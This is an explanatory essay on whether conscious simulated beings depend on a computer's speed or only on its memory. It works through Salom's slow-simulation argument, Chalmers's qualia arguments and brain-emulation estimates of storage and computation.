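# Does computing speed matter for conscious simulated beings, or only memory?

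## The claim that a slow computer could host conscious beings

To simulate a person, a computer would calculate, moment by moment, how the person's brain responds to its surroundings. Philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently detailed calculation would have experiences of its own or only describe them, as a weather forecast describes rain. Some of those who think it would have experiences hold that the computer's speed doesn't matter. On their view, a machine with enough memory could take a thousand years to calculate one second of a simulated life and still host the same experiences as a machine that calculates it in one second.

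In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, the physicist Igor Salom (2020) states the claim in its simplest form: the computer "need not be fast at all, only of a sufficient memory capacity". Salom does not believe that such a computer would be conscious. The claim is one step in an argument against explaining consciousness by classical physics, and Salom expects readers to find it hard to accept where the argument leads. The step still matters on its own, because anyone who accepts the premises but rejects Salom's conclusion has to decide what to think about very slow minds.

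Discussions of simulated people more often focus on how powerful the computers would be. Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the best known of them, imagines later generations running detailed simulations of their ancestors on "super-powerful computers". In his argument, that power explains how people could run a great many simulations. This does not imply that a single simulation needs a fast machine to contain someone, so Bostrom and Salom can both be right. Kochanski complains in *On Not Simulating a Universe* that writers on the subject pay far too much attention to computing power, which he considers irrelevant to the inhabitants of a simulated universe.

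### Consciousness, computation and two kinds of time

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) take this wording from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Consciousness in this sense includes pleasure and pain. It differs from intelligence, since a machine might conceivably answer every question well and feel nothing.

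Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or silicon chips carry it out. Campero and colleagues point out that its defenders have not settled what "the right computation" means. It could mean giving the right output for every input, or it could also require getting there by the right method, since two programs can sort the same list by different steps. Neither definition specifies how long the computation takes. A table of inputs and outputs leaves out timing, and computer scientists usually define an algorithm as a series of changes of state that have an order but no particular duration. Anyone who thinks computation in this sense is sufficient must therefore accept that speed doesn't matter. It remains an open question whether the definition leaves out something that consciousness requires. Campero and colleagues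 include physical time among the fourteen objections they list to consciousness in digital machines, and they say that a view on which timing matters would break with the letter of computational functionalism, though arguably not with its spirit.

The Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard way to define computation exactly. It has a long tape of symbols and a head that moves along the tape one square at a time, following a fixed table of instructions. For each combination of the symbol under the head and the head's internal state, the table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it on the tape. At each stage, the universal machine uses the description to look up what the other machine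 would do.

Turing explained the consequences in a lecture of February 1947, which Jack Copeland later edited. The universal machine stays simple because all the complexity of the machine it imitates goes onto the tape, but this makes it slow. If a problem needs three million stored entries, and any of them may be needed next, Turing estimated that the head would travel past a million entries, on average, to reach each one. He compared this to looking up references in a papyrus scroll. So a universal Turing machine with enough tape can do what a supercomputer does, only far more slowly. If computation is what matters for consciousness, it is hard to see why the Turing machine should be inferior to the supercomputer in any respect except speed.

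The host computer is the physical machine, made of any material, that runs the simulation. Its memory capacity is the number of bits it can hold at once. Clocks outside the simulation measure host time, and clocks inside it measure simulated time. The slowdown factor is host time divided by simulated time, so a factor above 1 means the simulation runs slower than real time. For example, GeekWire reported that a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the full Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds for each second of simulated brain activity, a slowdown factor of up to 32.

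Salom's claim applies only to closed simulations, which contain both the beings and their surroundings and take no input from outside while they run.

### A thousand years for one second

Salom's example is far more extreme than the mouse cortex. In the paper's appendix, the computer slows until it needs a thousand years to simulate one second. A thousand years is about 3.2 × 10^10 seconds, so the simulation runs about 32 billion times slower than real time. At that rate, familiar events would take the following lengths of time.

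| Simulated time | Host time |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 years |
| 1 minute | 60,000 years |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million years |
| 1 day | 86 million years |
| 70 years | about 2.2 trillion years |

The last figure is about 160 times the present age of the universe. No one proposes to build the machine, but the example is useful because the computer is so slow that if speed matters to consciousness at all, it should matter here.

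The main text of the paper gives another illustration, in which the simulation runs ten times slower. Salom imagines that the program sets aside a million symbols as a crude black-and-white screen, a thousand by a thousand, so that a patient observer could watch the simulated being walk about. The program redraws the screen every tenth of a simulated second, and Salom suggests that the host computer might take a thousand years to produce each frame. A simulated second therefore takes ten thousand years, which raises the slowdown factor to about 3.2 × 10^11. The argument does not depend on which slowdown is used, but figures calculated for one illustration do not apply to the other.

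The phrase "a thousand years per second" can cause a more serious confusion. It can describe a host computer that needs a thousand years to simulate one second, as in Salom's example, or one that simulates a thousand years in one second. In the second case, the slowdown factor (host time divided by simulated time) is about 3.2 × 10^-11, and whole simulated civilisations could rise and fall within a few seconds of host time. The two cases differ in speed by a factor of about 10^21. Someone who thinks that host time is irrelevant to experience would treat them alike in that respect, but they raise very different practical and moral questions.

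### How Salom reaches the claim

Salom starts by assuming that classical physics is enough to explain both how the brain works and how consciousness arises, an assumption he thinks most brain research shares. "Classical" here means the physics of the nineteenth century, in which matter always has definite properties and each state of the world fixes the next. From this assumption Salom derives a chain of "theorems", a word he puts in quotation marks because the subject does not allow mathematical proof.

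Salom's argument begins by comparing a human actor with an android that looks like him, reacts as he does, reports pain and joy as he does, and can puzzle over its own consciousness without prompting. Salom argues that either both have experiences of the same general level or neither does, because no objective test could show that one has experiences and the other doesn't. A difference between them would have to be a real property that nobody could measure, which the assumption of classical physics excludes.

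This step is the most open to objection. The android and the actor differ measurably in what goes on inside their heads, and philosophers who identify experiences with particular brain processes will say that this is the difference that matters. Salom answers that we came to connect brains with experience only through behaviour, including people's reports of what they feel, so no theory about inner workings could ever be confirmed if it conflicted with the behavioural evidence. This is a strong argument about what anyone could find out, but a weaker one about what is true.

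The claim about speed doesn't need this premise. Salom next argues that a brain obeying classical physics is a finite machine that a computer can simulate to any desired precision, particle by particle if necessary, though a model of each neuron would probably be enough. A computational functionalist can start from this step. If the computer reproduces the brain's inner processing as well as its outward behaviour, it performs the same computation, which functionalists consider sufficient for consciousness.

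In Salom's thought experiment, such a computer controls the android. It need not sit in the android's head; it could be in the next building, connected by radio, and one large machine could control several androids at once. The machine receives the signals from their cameras and microphones as digital data. At some point it replaces these with signals it has calculated from a virtual copy of the room the androids are standing in. For a while, the calculated signals hardly differ from the ones the sensors would have sent. The androids may later notice flaws in their new surroundings, but Salom sees no reason why the switch should end their consciousness. Their metal bodies no longer affect what happens to them and can be turned off, which leaves a closed simulation with conscious inhabitants.

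Speed stops mattering only once the simulation is closed. While an android has a body in the real world, its computer must keep up with events there, and Salom accepts that the android cannot behave like a human being unless the machine does its calculations in real time. In a closed simulation, the computer does not have to respond to anything outside, and the inhabitants can measure time only against other simulated events, so they would not notice a general slowdown. Salom concludes that the computer can be arbitrarily slow.

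The step-by-step presentation makes a gap in the argument easy to miss. The argument starts from the principle that equal behaviour means equal consciousness, and Salom grants that, strictly speaking, this principle requires real-time performance. The slow simulation behaves like a human being only in relation to its own simulated doors and clocks, not by any outside clock. To infer that the slow machine hosts consciousness because the fast one does, Salom needs the further premise that a change no inhabitant could notice makes no difference to what the inhabitants experience. A functionalist would not need this premise, because they would have ruled out any role for speed at the start.

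### What Salom uses the claim for

Because speed no longer matters to the argument, Salom can choose hardware as crude as a wooden Turing machine that stamps symbols in the sand of a beach. Salom's final theorem is that a classical brain has no more power to produce experience than writing out a certain very long number. Salom finds it incredible that writing a number could cause pain but is certain that humans feel pain, and so rejects the assumption about classical physics on which the argument depends.

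Salom instead offers a conjecture from quantum mechanics. When a quantum measurement yields one of several possible outcomes, new information enters the world, and Salom suggests that experience accompanies this event. On this account, an android with a computer for a brain might still be conscious, because the light falling on its cameras brings in unpredictable events from outside. A closed simulation on a deterministic computer has no such events, so Salom denies that anyone in it feels anything. That conclusion would be the same if the simulation ran in real time or a million times faster. The argument therefore supports neither the view that slow machines can be conscious nor the view that slowness would prevent consciousness.

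### Turing on storage and speed

The idea that memory matters more than speed predates Salom's paper and goes back to the first electronic computers. In his 1947 lecture (in Copeland's edition), Turing said that a machine needs speed to be commercially valuable and a large store to do more than rather trivial operations. He concluded that storage was "the more fundamental requirement". The machine he was then designing would hold about 200,000 binary digits, which he thought comparable with the memory of a minnow.

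Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, also treated memory as a bigger obstacle than speed. He discussed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human being and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play well, while the computer then working at Manchester had about 165,000. "It is probably not necessary to increase the speed of operations", he wrote, because the parts of a modern machine that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He repeated the judgement in a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, saying that the computers of the day probably lacked the storage to imitate a brain, "though they may well have the speed".

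These passages support Salom's claim less than they might seem to. Turing thought that the machines were already fast enough, which does not mean he thought speed was irrelevant. He wrote in the 1950 paper that a computer which is to mimic another machine must work "sufficiently fast" as well as having adequate storage, and he treated all digital computers as equivalent only with "considerations of speed apart". He was also writing about intelligent performance, not about what it might be like to be the machine, and had set aside the question whether machines can think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

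Unlike Salom's closed simulation, the imitation game has an interrogator who waits for replies. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add two numbers and answers after a pause of about 30 seconds. With a slowdown factor of 3.2 × 10^10, the pause would last 30,000 years, and the interrogator could easily tell which player was the machine.

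## Why those inside could not tell how fast the computer runs

Salom calls the claim that a closed simulation can run arbitrarily slowly "Lemma 2" (a lemma is a small result used in a longer proof). The proof in the appendix is informal. Someone pauses a simulation containing conscious androids for ten seconds. The androids notice no gap, because their lives pick up where they stopped. Salom argues that they could not notice a slowdown either, even if each simulated second took a thousand years to run.

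Under certain conditions, one can prove that running the computer faster or slower would not change any clock, memory or report inside the simulation. Salom also needs to assume that a change nobody inside could notice leaves their experience the same, and this assumption is harder to defend.

### The proof

Let s(0) be the complete state of the simulated world at the start, including the position of every object, the condition of every simulated neuron and the reading on every clock. The program is a rule, F, that takes each state to the next:

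s(k+1) = F(s(k))

Each step moves simulated time forward by a fixed amount, say a thousandth of a second. The host time a step takes depends on the machine and does not appear in the rule.

Suppose a fast computer and a slow one start from the same state s(0) and apply the same F. F gives only one result for each state, so if the computers are in the same state at step k, they are also in the same state at step k+1. By induction, they are in the same state at every step. This holds however long the steps take, even if the slow computer stops for a century between two of them.

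Anything a simulated person could use to notice the delay is part of the state. The reading on her watch at step k depends only on s(k), and so do her memories, the words she is speaking and any suspicion registered in her simulated brain. Since s(k) is the same on both machines, so are all of these.

*Simulating space and time* (2010) gives an example from the Game of Life, a program in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. A run that takes twenty minutes on one computer takes two seconds on a faster one. A creature made of pixels would live through the same number of events in both runs, so the same amount of time would pass for it. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* extends the idea to a three-dimensional grid large enough to hold a human mind and its surroundings, with no input or output. At each step the whole world is an array of numbers,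 and a slow computer produces the same arrays in the same order as a fast one.

### A falling cup

Suppose a simulated woman drops a cup from 80 centimetres while a simulated stopwatch times the fall. The stopwatch is a counter that goes up by one at each step of the program, and each step covers a thousandth of a simulated second. Under normal gravity the cup takes about 0.404 seconds to fall, or 404 steps. The fast host computes each step in a thousandth of a second, so it keeps pace with real time. The slow host takes a year per step, which gives Salom's thousand years per simulated second.

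| | Fast host | Slow host |
|---|---|---|
| Host time per step | 0.001 seconds | 1 year |
| Steps until the cup lands | 404 | 404 |
| Reading on her stopwatch | 0.404 seconds | 0.404 seconds |
| Host time until the cup lands | 0.404 seconds | 404 years |

A simulated person who distrusts her stopwatch can count her heartbeats or watch a candle burn down. Each check compares one simulated process with another, and a slow computer slows both by the same factor. If she thinks "that was quick", she has the thought at the same steps of the simulation on a fast computer or a slow one, although on the slow one it may take three centuries.

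An engineer could also pause the slow host at step 200, when the cup is about 60 centimetres above the floor. The stopwatch would read 200 throughout the pause and 201 at the next step. No steps run during the pause, so the simulated person could not notice that the cup had stopped in the air.

### What the proof assumes

The program must not read the host's clock. Many programs do. A video game may check how much real time has passed since the last frame and move everything forward by that amount. On a very slow machine, the cup would then jump from her hand to the floor in a single step, and she might well notice. Programs that divide the work among several processors can have a similar problem, because the result may depend on which processor finishes first. *RepliCore* (2026), a system for running simulations in web browsers, avoids this by changing the state only at fixed steps of simulated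 time. The speed of its processors then affects how long a user waits but not the sequence of states.

The simulation must also take no input from outside. With input, the rule becomes s(k+1) = F(s(k), u(k)), where u(k) is the input that has arrived by step k, which depends on how much host time has passed. If the woman had a live view of a garden outside the computer, each step on the slow host would show her the garden a year later, and trees would grow and disappear before she could blink.

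Hardware errors are a less obvious way for the computer's speed to affect the simulation. Suppose the host computer suffers one uncorrected memory error a day. If the simulation runs in real time, that is one error per simulated day, but if the host takes a thousand years to compute each simulated second, it is about 365,000 errors per simulated second. A simulated person's world might fall apart around her, and she could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with it. A slow host therefore needs much better error correction than a fast one.

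Salom allows the program to simulate chance events with pseudo-random numbers, which a formula generates, or with a list of truly random numbers supplied in advance. Both can be part of the starting state, so the proof still applies. If the machine instead draws random numbers from physical noise as it runs, the fast and slow runs will diverge, but neither will contain any clue to its speed as long as the noise has the same statistical pattern at every speed.

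To go unnoticed, the slowdown also has to affect everything equally. *Simulating space and time* compares the slowing of time in relativity to an overloaded computer, which processes fewer events for a twin in a fast rocket than for the twin at home. When the twins meet, their states visibly differ because one has aged less. A host computer that finishes every part of one step before starting the next cannot make two people age differently merely by being slow.

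A simulated person could still have a true belief about how fast the computer runs. The programmers might leave an honest letter in her desk before starting the simulation, telling her that each of her seconds will take a thousand years to compute. But if they changed their minds and used a faster machine, she would find the same letter and have just as much reason to believe it.

### Unnoticed differences

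The proof shows that the woman will say the same things at any speed, and it would hold even if the simulation had no experiences at all. Her simulated brain would still produce the words "that was quick" at the same step. Her failure to report a change is therefore no evidence that her experience has stayed the same.

Real experience may contain differences that nobody notices. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) takes seriously the hypothesis that ordinary human consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps, because we would not be conscious during them. False memories can also hide a difference. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus false memories of five earlier minutes. In the final minute, neither sufferer can tell which case they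 are in, but the one who was in pain for all six minutes has suffered far more.

That example suggests comparing whole experiences moment by moment, which requires deciding which moments to compare. Mogensen imagines a woman, Simone, whose lifelong brain activity is recreated in digital copies, some of which finish in under an hour while others run for decades. If we match moments by clocks outside the simulation, the copies are easy to tell apart, because after ten minutes one may be a child and another an old woman. If we match them by how much of its life each copy has completed, the copies are indistinguishable. Mogensen objects that the second method assumes that time outside the simulation doesn't matter, just as the first assumes that it does.

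The proof matches moments by step number. This works for comparing what copies remember or say when the cup lands, but it leaves out the host time that each experience occupies. *Temporal Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes consciousness being located in time from time showing up within consciousness. If the simulated woman watched a two-hour film on the slow host, her viewing would take 7.2 million years of host time, while she would be aware of two hours passing. Salom's own account implies this, since under his third theorem experiences occur in step with the physical process that produces them. Lemma 2 is about how much time seems to her to pass, and does not settle whether the amount of host time matters in some other way, such as to how bad a pain is.

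### Premises that would close the gap

Computational functionalism closes the gap, because both hosts carry out the same computation. A critic can ask why the computation should be enough if its definition leaves out time. Mogensen points out that opponents of computational theories have long treated this omission as a defect, since real thinking unfolds in time, and that defenders usually respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. He concludes that a model without time is probably incomplete, so this omission is a poor reason to think speed is irrelevant. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that the missing timing affects experience, because an incomplete model can still include everything consciousness depends on.

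Some versions of functionalism do include speed. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* distinguishes a "theoretical" version, about a perfect simulation of a brain down to its atoms, from a "practical" version, about a coarser simulation on a computer that would fit on the Earth. Only the practical version requires the simulation to run at the speed of the real world. Someone who accepts only that version need not believe that beings simulated on very slow machines would be conscious.

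Salom relies instead on his behavioural theorem, that equal behaviour means equal consciousness. He understands behaviour broadly enough to include brain scanner readings, if a paralysed patient could answer yes or no only that way. One could extend the principle to slow simulations by counting responses to simulated events, since the woman hears the crash and flinches at the same steps on either host. But we learned to connect behaviour with experience from people who behave at roughly normal speed, so the extension assumes much of what it is meant to establish. Salom's fourth theorem, that an identical physical process produces an identical experience each time it occurs, doesn't help. The slow host goes through the same states as the fast one, but each state lasts longer, so the physical process is different.

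In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) argues, without first assuming functionalism, that experience depends only on a system's functional organisation. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Functional organisation consists of the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on any inputs. It has the same form as the rule F and also specifies no rate.

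Chalmers asks what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that did the same job. If the all-silicon system felt nothing, then experience either vanished at a single replacement, which would be a strange jump in the laws of nature, or faded gradually. If it faded, someone halfway along would see dull pink and sincerely insist that it was bright red, even though his reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the silicon system would be conscious.

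The argument can be adapted to speed. In a series of about 2,400 host computers, each one per cent slower than the one before, the first could run a program in real time and the last could take a thousand years to simulate one second. All of them would run the same program. If the slowest hosted no experience, then either experience disappeared between two computers that differ in speed by one per cent, or some of the computers in between hosted people who were badly wrong about what they felt.

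In a second thought experiment, surgeons fit a person with a silicon copy of one small brain circuit and a switch between the copy and the original. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produced red ones, an apple would change from looking red to looking blue, or back, each time someone pressed the switch, and the person would notice nothing. Chalmers admits that this argument does not rule out an effect of speed, because a circuit from a much slower system would send its signals too late for the rest of the brain. The surgeons could slow the whole system down before swapping the circuit in, but then they would not be testing the change in speed. Chalmers allows that a change in speed might alter experience, but thinks it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed did so when nothing else could.

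In a simulation, a slow chip can take over part of the person's brain because the program waits for it before starting the next step. This wait slows down the whole person, so the switch now tests whether overall speed matters. The proof guarantees that she will not report any difference, however often someone presses the switch. Anyone who thinks her experience would change has to accept that it could change dramatically without her noticing, even while she was paying full attention.

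Some philosophers accept this. Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in such a case. Dietrich (1998) argues that the dancing-qualia argument has a gap that cannot be closed. Chalmers concedes that unnoticed changes are logically possible and claims only that they are very implausible. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, he has since come to consider the fading argument stronger than the dancing one.

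Mogensen's reply to the fading argument relies on vagueness. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the system still counts as a brain. Mogensen suggests that for someone halfway through the process, there may be no fact about whether he has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a faded one. He is therefore not mistaking a dull pink for something more vivid, and his experience doesn't disappear at a sharp point. A critic could say the same about speed if consciousness required fast enough activity and "fast enough" were vague. The critic would still need a reason to think speed matters at all. Some theories of consciousness give one by tying experience to physical processes that have their own timing. If one of those theories is right, the effect of speed is not arbitrary, and Chalmers's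 main reason for dismissing it no longer applies.

Mogensen also gives a stricter definition of a functional duplicate, in which two systems must be in corresponding states "at corresponding times". If these times are measured by a clock outside the simulation, a slow simulation is not a duplicate and Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to it. Chalmers evidently doesn't mean this, because he speaks of duplicates that are much faster or slower than the original. But without an independent argument about speed, calling the slow system a duplicate only restates the claim that speed is irrelevant.

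Chalmers's argument is the best of these reasons to think that the slow simulation feels the same, because it makes the alternative look implausible without assuming a definition of consciousness that excludes timing. But it rests on a judgement of plausibility and is much weaker than the proof that nobody inside could detect the slowdown.

### The comparison with relativity

Einstein's theory of relativity seems to offer a real example of slowed consciousness. In *The pen and paper argument*, Vasco doubts that anyone could create a conscious being by working through a program by hand, even over many years. A reader named Toby replies that a moment of experience lasting a thousand years is not strange. If we sent Vasco on a spaceship at close to the speed of light, everything in his brain would slow down by our clocks, and nobody would conclude that he had stopped being conscious. To match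 Salom's example, the ship would have to travel only about five parts in 10^22 slower than light.

Vasco answers that he would age normally in his own frame of reference, as measured by clocks travelling with him. The comparison works only if his brain slows down by those clocks too. Toby replies that the Earth's frame of reference is equally valid, and that the electrical impulses in Vasco's brain really do travel more slowly in that frame.

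Both descriptions are correct, but all observers agree on proper time, which is the time an ideal clock would measure if it travelled along with a process. Mogensen uses proper time to explain how a pain can have an objective duration despite relativity. In every reference frame, one second of proper time passes in the traveller's brain for each second the traveller experiences, while a thousand years of proper time pass in the slow host for each second the simulated woman experiences.

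If the fast computer is put on the spaceship and the slow one stays on Earth, both take a thousand years by Earth clocks to simulate one second. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires rapid physical processes can still say that only the computer on the ship hosts experiences, because a clock on the ship would show it running at its usual speed. The relativity comparison gives that person no reason to change their mind. It does answer a cruder objection, that one second of experience cannot take a thousand years by our clocks, because a second of the traveller's experience does take that long.

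Vasco suggests that the nearest real equivalent to a brain that has slowed down by its own clock is a brain preserved by freezing, which he doesn't think is conscious. But a frozen brain is hardly active at all, so we can learn little from it about a brain whose neurons still fire in the usual order, but years apart.

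## How much memory and how many steps a simulated mind needs

Computer scientists distinguish between memory capacity, number of steps and speed, which Salom does not do in claiming that a slow computer needs only enough memory. The number of steps is how many basic operations the program performs to get from one simulated moment to another, and speed is how many of those operations the host computer completes per second of host time.

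A slow host needs as much memory as a fast one and has to perform as many steps, but it can take longer to perform them. Suppose a program needs 10^15 operations to simulate one second of a woman's life. A host that breaks down after 10^14 operations has simulated only a tenth of that second, however much memory it has. A closed simulation therefore needs not only enough memory but also a host that lasts long enough to finish it.

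A computer that runs a simulated mind slowly can use more kinds of memory. A fast computer has to keep its data in chips that the processors can read almost instantly, while a slow one can keep the same data on magnetic tape or as marks in sand. The slow computer still needs at least as many bits as the fast one.

### How memory limits the length of a life

A machine with n bits can be in at most 2^n different states, if those bits include everything that affects what it does next, such as the position of a tape head. Counting its starting state, the machine has occupied a state 2^n + 1 times after 2^n steps, so it must have been in at least one state twice. If it is deterministic and takes no input, it then repeats the steps between those two occurrences forever. A machine with three bits, for example, must return to an earlier state within eight steps.

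A simulated person would not notice the repetition, because her memories would return to their earlier state along with everything else. A slower host would take longer by outside clocks to reach the repetition, but would not give her extra simulated time.

A memory large enough to hold a brain has far more possible states than a simulated lifetime needs. With 5 × 10^15 bits, which is near the bottom of the published estimates, the number of possible states has about 1.5 × 10^15 digits. A life of seventy years, simulated in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, takes about 2.2 × 10^13 steps, and 45 bits are enough to give each step its own number. A simulated person who lived long enough would run out of room for memories well before the machine ran out of states, and would have to lose old memories to form new ones.

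The limit does rule out an endless life without repetition on a finite, closed, deterministic machine. Supplying a list of random numbers in advance doesn't help, because the list takes up some of the n bits. A machine that draws random numbers from physical noise as it runs can avoid repeating the same loop, because the same state may then lead to different next states.

### Estimates for a human brain

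According to Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*, the human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. A program that stores one 32-bit number for each synapse needs 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes. This estimate is too low if a synapse takes several numbers to describe, or if other parts of the cell matter.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a much wider range in 2008, in a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of reproducing a brain's workings on a computer. As Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recount, the roadmap put the storage for a human brain at anywhere from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. To run in real time, the computer would need between 10^15 and 10^30 floating-point operations per second. (A floating-point operation is a single addition, subtraction,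 multiplication or division of numbers written in a form of scientific notation.)

The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models with different levels of detail. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky container of charge that fires when it fills to a threshold, and takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. A modeller can also divide each neuron into many compartments and apply the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each one. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computation that researchers can usually simulate only billionths of a second or less.

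For 86 billion neurons, the simplest model requires between 3.4 × 10^14 and 3.4 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. Synapses can require far more. Simulations typically update every neuron and synapse each tenth of a millisecond, so 100 trillion synapses require 10^18 updates per simulated second. If neurons fire seven times a second on average, a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives makes about 7 × 10^14 updates per simulated second. The choice of programming method can therefore change the number of steps more than a thousandfold without changing which neurons the program simulates.

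Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached a narrower range after consulting more than thirty experts. He found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second would be enough. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 at under ten per cent. He was estimating what a computer needs to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software and enough memory, not what it needs to have experiences. A machine could match human performance by methods quite unlike the brain's.

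A computational functionalist who thinks the method matters needs the estimates for what Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation. They say a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style with far less data than her brain contains, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. In the rest of this discussion, "simulation" means what they call an emulation.

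Even the modern estimates leave out parts of what a simulated person would need. Zanichelli and colleagues work through two human-scale models, one simple and one moderately complex. Neither can form new memories, because neither includes the long-term changes in synapses that learning requires. A person simulated that way could not remember the start of a long conversation. The estimates also cover only the brain, while a closed simulation has to include the person's surroundings and at least some kind of body.

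The range of storage estimates matters more to Salom's claim than the range of speed estimates, because running a program more slowly does not reduce the memory it needs. The supercomputer El Capitan has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, or about 4.3 × 10^16 bits, which is over eight times the roadmap's lowest figure. Storing the highest figure would take about 260 billion El Capitans. Neuroscientists have not yet done the research that would show whether people already have enough memory or may never have it.

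### How fast the host would have to be

If a simulated second takes 10^15 operations, a host that spends a thousand years computing it performs about 32,000 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to compute the same simulated second. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work at that rate and lost no time passing on their results, they would finish in about a day and a half.

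Other estimates of the number of steps change these figures in proportion.

| Operations per simulated second | Speed needed for 1,000 years per simulated second | Time for one person at one operation a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 320 a second | 320,000 years |
| 10^15 | 32,000 a second | 32 million years |
| 10^17 | 3.2 million a second | 3.2 billion years |
| 10^21 | 32 billion a second | 32 trillion years |
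| 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^19 a second | 3.2 × 10^22 years |

In the last row, even a computer that takes a thousand years to simulate one second must be about eighteen times as fast as El Capitan, which performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second. Picturing Salom's computer as a feeble machine therefore assumes that a brain's requirements are near the lower estimates.

### The Turing machine on the beach

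These speeds assume a computer that can fetch any item from its memory directly, but Salom's wooden Turing machine has to move along its tape step by step to reach an item. A rough calculation can test Salom's figure of a thousand years per frame, where each frame covers a tenth of a simulated second.

Suppose the tape holds 5 × 10^15 symbols, the roadmap's lowest storage estimate, and the program needs 10^14 operations per frame. If each operation moves the head past about a third of the tape, as in Turing's papyrus-scroll estimate, the head makes about 1.7 × 10^29 moves per frame. This doesn't count the extra moves for looking up instructions and doing arithmetic one symbol at a time. At one move a second, a frame takes about 5 × 10^21 years.

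A better program would sweep the head along the whole tape, updating each part of the brain as it passed. With a thousand updates per frame and one sweep per update, the head would make 5 × 10^18 moves, and a frame would take about 160 billion years. Even this estimate is too low. Salom points out that some universal machines have only two internal states. With so few states, the head can carry almost no information from one neuron to another on the far side of the beach, so it would have to go back and forth many times.

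To produce a frame in a thousand years by the sweeping method, the head would have to make about 160 million moves a second. If the symbols are ten centimetres apart, it would travel at 16,000 kilometres a second, about five per cent of the speed of light. With the papyrus-scroll method, even a head moving at the speed of light would need nearly two trillion years per frame. If each symbol fills a square ten centimetres across, the tape would cover 50 million square kilometres of sand, an area about a third of the Earth's land.

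The machine that Salom describes, with the simplest hardware, would therefore take vastly longer than a thousand years per frame. This doesn't damage the argument, because Lemma 2 allows any slowdown and Salom gives the figure only in passing.

In a later version of the thought experiment, the wooden head writes each new state of the tape on a fresh row and never erases anything, which Salom admits wastes both time and sand. On the sweeping estimate, a single frame would fill about 2.5 × 10^34 squares. No fixed amount of memory is enough for this machine, because it needs more with every step of the simulated life.

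### Brain simulations so far

Real simulations of large brains have run much faster than Salom's example. On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a model with 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes his account that this took 50 days on 27 three-gigahertz processors, which is about 4.3 million times slower than real time. Together the processors went through about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles, so a real program can use far more than 10^15 steps even with simple neurons.

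In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a model with 86 billion neurons ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Its slowdown factor was 65 when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 at 15 times a second and 118.8 at 30. So if someone lived in a closed simulation of this kind, moments of intense brain activity would take longer to compute than quiet ones, but by the proof in the previous section, she would have no way to notice.

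The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, which ran up to 32 times slower than real time, used its computing power for detail instead of size. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that it has only about ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) describes each neuron as a tree of interacting compartments. Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10^17 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need 12.7 billion years to do that many. So if the machine worked anywhere near its peak speed, the simulation used more arithmetic in 32 seconds of running than a person could do by hand in the age of the universe.

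Newer projects have concentrated on size. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes a team that showed it could scale a network to 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, the size of the human cerebral cortex, on the supercomputer JUPITER. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator for the same number of synapses on another machine, LineShine. None of these projects simulates a person and their world as a closed system, but they suggest that a computer with enough memory for a brain-sized network of simple neurons could also run it within a few orders of magnitude of real time. Slowing it by a factor of 32 billion would require a deliberate choice or a very unusual computer.

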